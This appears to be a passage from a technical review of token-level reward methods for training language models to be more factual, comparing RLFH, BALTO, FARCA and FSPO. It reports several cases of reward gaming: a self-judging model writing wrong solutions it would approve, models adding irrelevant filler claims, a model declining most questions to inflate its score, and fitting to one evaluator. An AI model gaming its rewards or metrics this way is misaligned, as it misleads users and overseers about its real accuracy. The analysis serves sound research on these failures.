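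The weight measures how much a verdict depends on the evidence. The verifier correctly gives the invented claim about bees a low score, but there is no evidence to remove, so the weight is also low. FARCA then makes the invention more likely because the rest of the rollout scored well. In the last example, the verdict depends strongly on one sentence that the verifier misread, so the wrong verdict gets almost full weight.

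Contradicted claims can cause a similar problem. The first example assumes that the verifier's score returns to neutral when the contradicting sentence is removed. But the verifier measures support, and a claim that the evidence never mentions has no more support than a contradicted one. If both score −0.8, removing the sentence doesn't change the score, and a correct rejection gets a weight of only 0.31. FARCA's average correction strengths were almost equal for contradicted and supported claims, which is weak evidence that the problem wasn't severe in training.

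### Does the weight identify reliable verdicts?

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on human-labelled claims from their pilot study, using three verifiers: HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck. They sorted each verifier's verdicts into four groups by how much the score changed after removing the most relevant evidence. Accuracy rose from each group to the next for all three verifiers.

This supports using the score change, but the groups may also contain different kinds of claims. If supported claims tend to have larger changes and are easier to judge, accuracy would rise with the size of the change even if the change were uninformative among supported claims alone. Testing accepted and rejected claims separately would rule this out.

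The training experiment also leaves open whether FARCA's advantage comes from giving more weight to the right verdicts or just from giving less weight to all of them. When Xie and colleagues set every weight to 1, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average on four hallucination benchmarks fell from 25.36 to 24.43. But the average weight in the full method was 0.512, so this change roughly doubled the influence of the verdicts. It also increased the part of the rollout's reward that comes from claim scores. A run with every weight fixed at 0.512 would help separate the two explanations.

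The average score rose slightly with temperature, from 25.31 at 0.1 to 25.36 at 0.2 and 25.47 at 0.3. Higher temperatures make the weights more alike, so the score might have fallen if distinguishing between verdicts were important. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### When the model judges its own claims

BALTO and FARCA use a separate model to verify claims, but in RLFH the policy checks its own. Wen and colleagues retrieve Wikipedia passages for each claim and ask the policy whether the passages support it. The policy only has to compare the claim with the passages, so it can reject "1912" if a passage says "1911", even if it would have answered "1912" from memory.

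The scores below compare self-judging with fixed judges. They are averages of FActScore, without its length penalty, on two question-answering benchmarks and a set of biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the responses.

| Judge during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fixed | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | 0.666 | 0.675 |
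| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 0.668 | 0.679 |
| The policy itself | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Self-judging matched or beat every fixed judge on average, and it doesn't require loading a second model. But on biographies, Llama scored lower with self-judging (0.558) than with the Qwen judge (0.571) or a fixed copy of itself (0.575).

The choice of judge also affected how much the models wrote. After training with the Qwen judge, Llama gave 6.8 correct and 2.8 incorrect facts per biography, compared with 17.3 and 11.0 after self-judging. With a fixed copy of Llama as the judge, it gave 15.1 and 8.9. The shorter biographies therefore seem to come from using a different model as the judge, not from keeping the judge fixed.

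Self-judging is riskiest when the retrieved passages don't settle a claim. If the policy has wrongly learned that Curie won in 1912 and no passage gives the year, the mistake that produced the claim may also lead the policy to accept it. Wen and colleagues warn that models could validate their own errors in this way and make human verification difficult. Earlier work cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) also found that language models struggle to judge answers without a reference when they can't answer the question themselves. Adding judges may not solve this, because the 2026 paper finds that doubts shared by the judges remain when they are combined into a panel.

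*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows how self-judging can fail over a long training run. The reward kept rising while accuracy on reasoning problems fell sharply, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that it would approve when acting as evaluator. Supplying known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

RLFH uses reference passages to limit this kind of failure, but its training runs were also short. One pass through 10,000 questions in batches of 128 takes about 78 batches. Gupta and Joshi review a run that used the model's majority answer as the reference, and in that run the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over roughly 260 steps. Wen and colleagues compared the 72-billion-parameter grader's scores with human scores, but they don't report doing the same for the smaller policies that supplied the training verdicts.

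### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

The four methods treat an unmentioned claim, such as "Marie Curie kept bees", differently:

| Method | Verdict | Effect on the claim's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RLFH | "Vague" | A reward of −1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B or −1.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, before adjusting for informativeness |
| BALTO | "Incorrect", as a fabrication | −1 on the tokens marked as wrong |
| FSPO | Neutral | The rollout's advantage |
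| FARCA | Neutral, if the verifier scores it 0 | A reduced share of the rollout's advantage |

BALTO's rule suits answers that should contain only information from the supplied documents. In an open-ended biography, it would penalize true facts that are missing from those documents.

RLFH's penalty has this effect even on a model that knows its facts. Suppose the policy is certain of a fact, and the passages confirm it with probability q but otherwise don't mention it. With Qwen's reward values, the expected truthfulness reward is

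0.45 × q − 1.0 × (1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above 69%. With Llama's values (0.2 for a correct claim and −1.8 for a vague one), q must be above 90%. The separate informativeness reward lowers both thresholds, but the truthfulness reward still favours facts that Wikipedia covers well over facts the model knows equally well but Wikipedia may omit.

Giving vague claims a reward of 0 would remove this penalty, but the model could then improve its reward by replacing uncertain dates with details that nobody can check. For Qwen, a checkable claim with a 50% chance of being right has an expected truthfulness reward of −0.625, while a claim that no passage mentions would get 0.

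## What the experiments show about tracing scores to tokens

A researcher could test whether tracing helps by training the same model twice with the same verifier, rewards and algorithm. One run would give every token in a response the same advantage, and the other would apply each verdict only to the tokens it concerns. The experiments with RLFH, BALTO and FARCA come close to this design, but each also changes something else.

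### Rewards for responses, sentences and claims

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with rewards at three levels. The claim level is standard RLFH. At the sentence level, they put the feedback on the last token of each sentence, and at the response level they combined all of it into one value. They trained on questions from HotpotQA, which often require several facts, and tested on 256 other HotpotQA questions, 191 from the question-answering set SQuADv2, and the FActScore biographies. The table shows the average FActScore on these three sets and the share of biography prompts that each model answered:

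| Reward level | Qwen, average score | Qwen, biographies answered | Llama, average score | Llama, biographies answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 73.1% | 0.639 | 84.1% |
| Response | 0.651 | 65.4% | 0.647 | 87.9% |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 63.7% | 0.669 | 92.3% |
| Claim | 0.668 | 59.3% | 0.686 | 79.1% |

Claim rewards also gave the best score in five of the six combinations of model and test set. The exception was Llama on SQuADv2, where sentence rewards scored 0.789 and claim rewards 0.786.

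Part of the gain from claim rewards may come from refusals. FActScore leaves out prompts that the model declines, so declining to write about the most obscure people raises the score. On biographies, Qwen scored 0.493 with response rewards and 0.523 with claim rewards, but the share of prompts it answered was 6.1 percentage points lower with claim rewards. The model trained with response rewards would have gained as much by declining that many more prompts, if only 20% of its facts on them were correct.

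The gap between claim and response rewards can also depend on how scores are averaged. The reported FActScore is an average over responses, so a response with two facts counts as much as one with forty. Dividing the average number of correct facts by the average number of all facts gives long responses more weight. By this measure, Qwen's average over the three sets is 0.661 with response rewards and 0.675 with claim rewards, a gap close to the original one. For Llama, the gap shrinks from 0.039 to 0.004. On biographies, 63% of the facts from Llama's response-level version are correct, compared with 61% for its claim-level version.

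Llama gave more correct facts per response with claim rewards than with response rewards. It averaged 6.2 compared with 3.6 on HotpotQA, and the average was also higher on the other two sets. For this model, the benefit may have been more information at about the same accuracy.

The response-level run was also at a disadvantage because, with Wen and colleagues' PPO settings, a single reward at the end of a long biography has almost no direct effect on the opening words, as calculated earlier. GRPO would have avoided this problem by broadcasting the same advantage to every token. The experiment therefore compares frequent rewards with infrequent ones under PPO, which is not quite the same as comparing traced scores with broadcast ones.

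PPO may not be the whole explanation. In the same study, Llama reached 0.645 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, here ranked by FActScore. That is about the same as with response-level PPO, although DPO's training signal came from Qwen2.5-72B, which also graded the tests. But DPO was also at a disadvantage because it learned from responses collected before training.

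### BALTO compared with broadcasting

Li and colleagues used the same evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for every reinforcement learning method in their main comparison. Two of these methods are versions of GRPO that assign the same advantage to every token in a response. One gives a reward of 1 if the response contains no false claims and 0 otherwise, and the other uses the share of claims that are true as the reward.

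Their version of FSPO starts from the second reward and reverses conflicting advantages on claims instead of sentences. The table gives faithfulness in percent, with the Q-Score in parentheses:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, all or nothing | GRPO, share of true claims | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 (68.2) | 92.8 (86.8) | 94.5 (90.0) | 94.8 (92.2) | 97.5 (93.8) |
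| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 (40.4) | 89.8 (49.9) | 92.0 (67.9) | 73.1 (62.1) | 98.4 (70.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 (34.6) | 90.2 (35.3) | 91.7 (46.9) | 59.4 (48.7) | 92.5 (53.6) |
| Qwen3-4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 (80.3) | 97.8 (94.2) | 88.0 (81.7) | 95.8 (94.4) | 99.0 (95.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 (62.2) | 89.8 (19.1) | 93.1 (47.4) | 87.3 (50.0) | 94.0 (53.3) |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 (57.1) | 82.0 (19.1) | 78.2 (34.1) | 77.4 (33.2) | 88.7 (37.3) |

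BALTO had the highest faithfulness in every row and the highest Q-Score of any trained model. It beat the better of the two GRPO versions on faithfulness by 0.8 to 6.7 points, with an average of 3.2. It also led on both measures when Li and colleagues repeated the RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

However, most of the improvement in faithfulness didn't require tracing. On RAGTruth, GRPO with the share reward raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 40.4% to 92.0%. BALTO added another 6.4 points, which still matters to users because it reduces the share of responses with a false claim from 8.0% to 1.6%. On FinLLM-Eval, the two methods were less than a point apart.

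In RLFH, by contrast, response-level rewards achieved less than half of the total gain for Qwen and about a sixth for Llama. This is consistent with PPO's settings having held the response-level runs back, since GRPO's broadcast advantage doesn't fade with distance. The models, tasks and measures also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

BALTO assigns credit to different tokens than GRPO does, but it also does not compare a rollout with its group, balances penalties against rewards, and gives error-free responses no advantage. Comparing FSPO with the share-reward version of GRPO better isolates the effect of tracing than comparing BALTO with GRPO, because FSPO and that version use the same reward and verifier.

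The results of that comparison are mixed. On ConFiQA, FSPO was more faithful than GRPO, by 0.3 points for the larger model and 7.8 for the smaller. On the other two benchmarks, it was less faithful with both Qwen models. On FinLLM-Eval, the larger model's faithfulness was 59.4% with FSPO and 91.7% with GRPO, but FSPO's informativeness was higher, at 82.0% compared with 51.1%, and its Q-Score was slightly higher.

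FSPO rewards supported claims even in bad rollouts, which could explain both changes. A model that adds safe claims becomes more informative by this measure, but each new claim may be wrong. If every claim has a 99% chance of being true, a response with 10 claims has a 90% chance of having no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 74% chance. FSPO's responses could therefore be less faithful even if a smaller share of their claims were false.

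Precision alone doesn't make local credit work. When BALTO penalized whole false claims, its Q-Score fell below that of ordinary GRPO. FSPO shows that the balance between penalties and rewards also matters.

### Why the untrained model sometimes scores highest

Training appears to make Qwen3-4B worse when judged by Q-Score. With BALTO, the score falls from the untrained model's 62.2% to 53.3% on RAGTruth, and from 57.1% to 37.3% on FinLLM-Eval. Yet BALTO raised faithfulness on both benchmarks by more than 30 points.

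The Q-Score multiplies faithfulness by informativeness, which compares the number of claims in each response with the number in the untrained model's response. The untrained model's informativeness is therefore 100% by definition, and its Q-Score equals its faithfulness, while every trained model can lose points on both measures.

The informativeness measure counts false claims too. Suppose the untrained model writes the Curie sentence, with three true claims and one false one. A trained model that leaves out the Chemistry prize makes only three claims, all true, so its response counts as faithful but uninformative. To count as both faithful and informative, it would have to correct the year or add another claim.

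A fairer baseline would sample a second response from the untrained model and compare the number of claims in the two responses. This baseline would match BALTO's Q-Score if the second response had at least as many claims as the first in 86% of cases on RAGTruth and 65% on FinLLM-Eval. If the number of claims varies a lot between samples, the actual percentages could be closer to 50%.

Training with BALTO still causes some loss of content. On FinLLM-Eval, the BALTO-trained 4-billion-parameter model made fewer claims than the untrained model in 57.9% of its responses. Some of the missing claims were presumably false, but the metric doesn't show how many.

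### Measures that don't use the training evaluator

The same evaluator supplied BALTO's training signal and graded faithfulness, which could bias the results in BALTO's favor even though the other reinforcement learning methods used it too. BALTO receives the exact words that the evaluator flags, whereas GRPO receives one number per response, so BALTO may adapt more closely to both the evaluator's mistakes and its correct judgments.

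This evaluator rated Qwen3-8B trained with BALTO as more faithful on RAGTruth than the larger Claude Opus 4.8, at 98.4% compared with 96.3%. Training on similar tasks may have made the smaller model more faithful, or it may have taught the model to write responses that this evaluator rates highly.

Li and colleagues therefore report several other measures:

- For ConFiQA, a program compares each response with the answer in the supplied document and with the real-world answer that the document contradicts. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B scored 80.2 with BALTO, 74.4 with share-reward GRPO and 66.4 with FSPO.
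- DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better of two responses, seeing each pair in both orders. Other methods won fewer than half of these comparisons against BALTO in eleven of twelve match-ups. Their formula seems to count a tie as a loss for the other method, so a result such as 45.1% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge preferred BALTO.
- On MT-RAG, a set of conversations about retrieved documents, BALTO's responses overlapped most with reference answers. Its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest common subsequence, was 28.4, compared with 26.3 for share-reward GRPO and 25.2 for FSPO.

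BALTO lost only one match-up, with the smaller model on FinLLM-Eval, where DeepSeek chose share-reward GRPO in 57.7% of comparisons. BALTO's faithfulness score there was 10.5 points higher, so the two judges ranked the methods differently. DeepSeek was told to choose the response people would prefer, not the more accurate one.

The ConFiQA results for Qwen3-4B are harder to explain. BALTO scored 38.6 on the program's measure. A score below 50 means that responses matched the real-world answer more often than the document's answer, in this case by 22.8 percentage points. Yet the evaluator found no unsupported claim in 99.0% of the same model's responses. Either the evaluator missed many answers that contradicted the document, or the program counted mentions of the real-world answer that weren't the model's actual answer. The untrained model shows the same discrepancy, so BALTO didn't cause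 it, but the discrepancy makes the near-perfect faithfulness score less convincing.

### FARCA's smaller test of location

Xie and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,500 mathematics problems. They tested the models on four sets of questions about facts, common misconceptions and false answers. The table averages the four scores:

| Method | Where factual verdicts go | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
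|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 17.94 | 13.45 |
| GRPO | no factual verdicts | 23.21 | 18.03 |
| KnowRL | whole response | 22.66 | 17.95 |
| FSPO | reasoning step | 20.04 | 16.18 |
| FaithRL | reasoning step | 23.61 | 18.36 |
| FARCA | claim's words | 25.36 | 20.57 |

GRPO here rewards only the correct final answer and the required format. KnowRL also scores the facts in the model's reasoning and adds that score to the response's reward, while FaithRL gives less credit to reasoning steps that the evidence doesn't support. On these averages, KnowRL and FSPO both did worse than GRPO, which does no fact-checking.

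The methods use different rewards, so the table can't isolate the effect of location. The ablation mentioned earlier, which spread credit over each sentence, is more informative because it kept the same verifier and whole-rollout reward. It lowered Qwen's average from 25.36 to 24.40. Almost half of the drop came from HalluQA, a set of adversarial questions in Chinese.

This supports tracing scores to claims instead of sentences, but the effect is small. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with 817 questions, the two versions differ by 0.89 points, or about seven answers. Xie and colleagues also didn't train a version that broadcasts FARCA's own reward across the whole response, so their experiment can't show how much FARCA would gain over one score per response.

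The mathematics results suggest that other differences between the runs may matter. Xie and colleagues trained on the mathematics problems with standard GRPO, yet FARCA reached 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 53.2% for GRPO on the same data. The version that spread credit over sentences reached 61.0%, so locating credit more precisely explains little of the gain. If another difference in training caused most of it, that difference could also have affected the factual scores.

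FARCA's lead on the AIME competitions means less than it seems because each competition has only 30 problems, which makes one problem worth 3.33 points. FARCA's scores of 6.67% and 10.00% with Qwen correspond to two and three solved problems, and no other method solved more than one in either year.

The training data mattered more than how credit was assigned. Qwen trained with GRPO on mathematics alone averaged 9.67 on the four factual tests, and adding the factual questions to its training raised the average to 23.21. Assigning credit by claim instead of by sentence added about one point.

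### What one reward per response can achieve

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports much larger gains without tracing anything to tokens. It trains a model to reason before writing a long answer, and every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a response has T claims, of which F are supported, its reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference, otherwise 0)

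A response in the wrong format gets −1. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. On six sets of long-answer prompts, the share of supported claims rose by 23.1 percentage points on average, and responses contained 23% more supported claims. A judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's more than half the time.

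The detail and relevance terms address problems from earlier experiments. Rewarding precision alone led to short answers. Rewarding detail as well, but not relevance, let the model add correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

Such shortcuts are possible no matter which tokens receive the scores. A token-level method could also reward every word of an accurate digression, and BALTO's informativeness measure would count the digression's claims in the model's favour. RLFH at least rates how relevant each claim is.

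The paper shows that one score per response can produce large gains. It doesn't compare its reward with a token-level version, so tracing scores to tokens might still add to those gains. The gains aren't comparable with RLFH's because the training data, length of training and tests all differ.

### An attempt to reproduce the response-level results

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. The methods were *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, KnowRL, FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH. None of them traces a claim's score to the words that express it. FactAlign comes closest, with a training term for individual sentences, but the study doesn't test that term separately.

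For a fairer comparison, Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and gave each version the same tests, which included about 750 prompts for long answers and 1,817 short questions. No method made the model substantially more factual. Apart from an artefact of one-word answers, the only significant gain was small. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* scored 0.342 on biographies, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model, on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

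In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the original paper reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. This isn't strong evidence that the original method fails, because they trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and updated a small adapter instead of the whole model. They describe their run as a test of about a tenth of the original training, not of the method itself.

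Their analysis of the rewards is more useful for judging token-level methods. Among methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rose with the number of such claims. Its precision term rewards adding them even without the separate reward for detail, because a response with three claims, all true, gets 3/4 = 0.75, while one with ten gets 10/11 = 0.91.

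KnowRL shows how refusals can distort a score. When Amatya and colleagues tested its published model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, yet the score rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. The score counted only attempted questions, and the share the model declined had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%. RLFH's refusals increased much less, but its biography scores have the same weakness.

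FAITH made the opposite trade-off, answering almost every prompt, but with only a word or two. It had the highest unfiltered precision on biographies, 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response. Comparisons of RLFH, BALTO and FARCA with broadcasting would be easier to interpret if they reported precision at a fixed number of claims and a fixed share of answered prompts.

The study also tested VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If BALTO used VeriScore without checking rejected claims more carefully, about a third of the claims it penalized could be true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also trains with a version of VeriScore, but each wrong rejection only slightly changes the reward for the whole response.

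### Single runs and few replications

The studies of RLFH, BALTO and FARCA report no repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, so without repeated runs it is impossible to tell how much of a small gap is due to chance. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so their negative results have the same limitation.

Scoring adds more uncertainty. When Amatya and colleagues extracted claims twice from the same responses, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the responses. They also scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and the scores differed by 1.5 points out of 100. For comparison, claim rewards beat response rewards in RLFH by 1.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama, also out of 100, though RLFH used more prompts and a different scoring method.

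Test set size matters for BALTO too. All the faithfulness and informativeness percentages in its main results on FinLLM-Eval are consistent with a test set of 133 questions. If so, BALTO's lead over GRPO with the larger model, 92.5% to 91.7%, would be a single response. With the smaller model, its lead over the better version of GRPO would be nine responses.

The evidence also comes from small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer errors to correct. BALTO's evaluator classified 96.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's FinLLM-Eval responses as faithful without this training. With so few false claims, wrong rejections would make up a larger share of the penalties, as in the earlier calculation.

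FSPO is the only one of the four methods that appears in another team's results table. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it was usually less faithful than share-reward GRPO, and in Xie and colleagues', it scored below GRPO on seven of eight comparisons of factual accuracy. Both teams tested FSPO against a method of their own, and Li and colleagues changed FSPO's unit from sentences to claims. Li and colleagues left RLFH out of their main comparison because it relies on self-judging, and Xie and colleagues tested neither RLFH nor BALTO.

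Repeating some of these experiments would take fairly little compute. Wen and colleagues report that a training run usually takes less than an hour and a half on two machines with eight graphics processors each. Five runs at each of RLFH's three reward levels, for both models, would take less than two days on the same machines. Adding a version with GRPO would show whether response-level rewards still perform worse when every token receives them at full strength.
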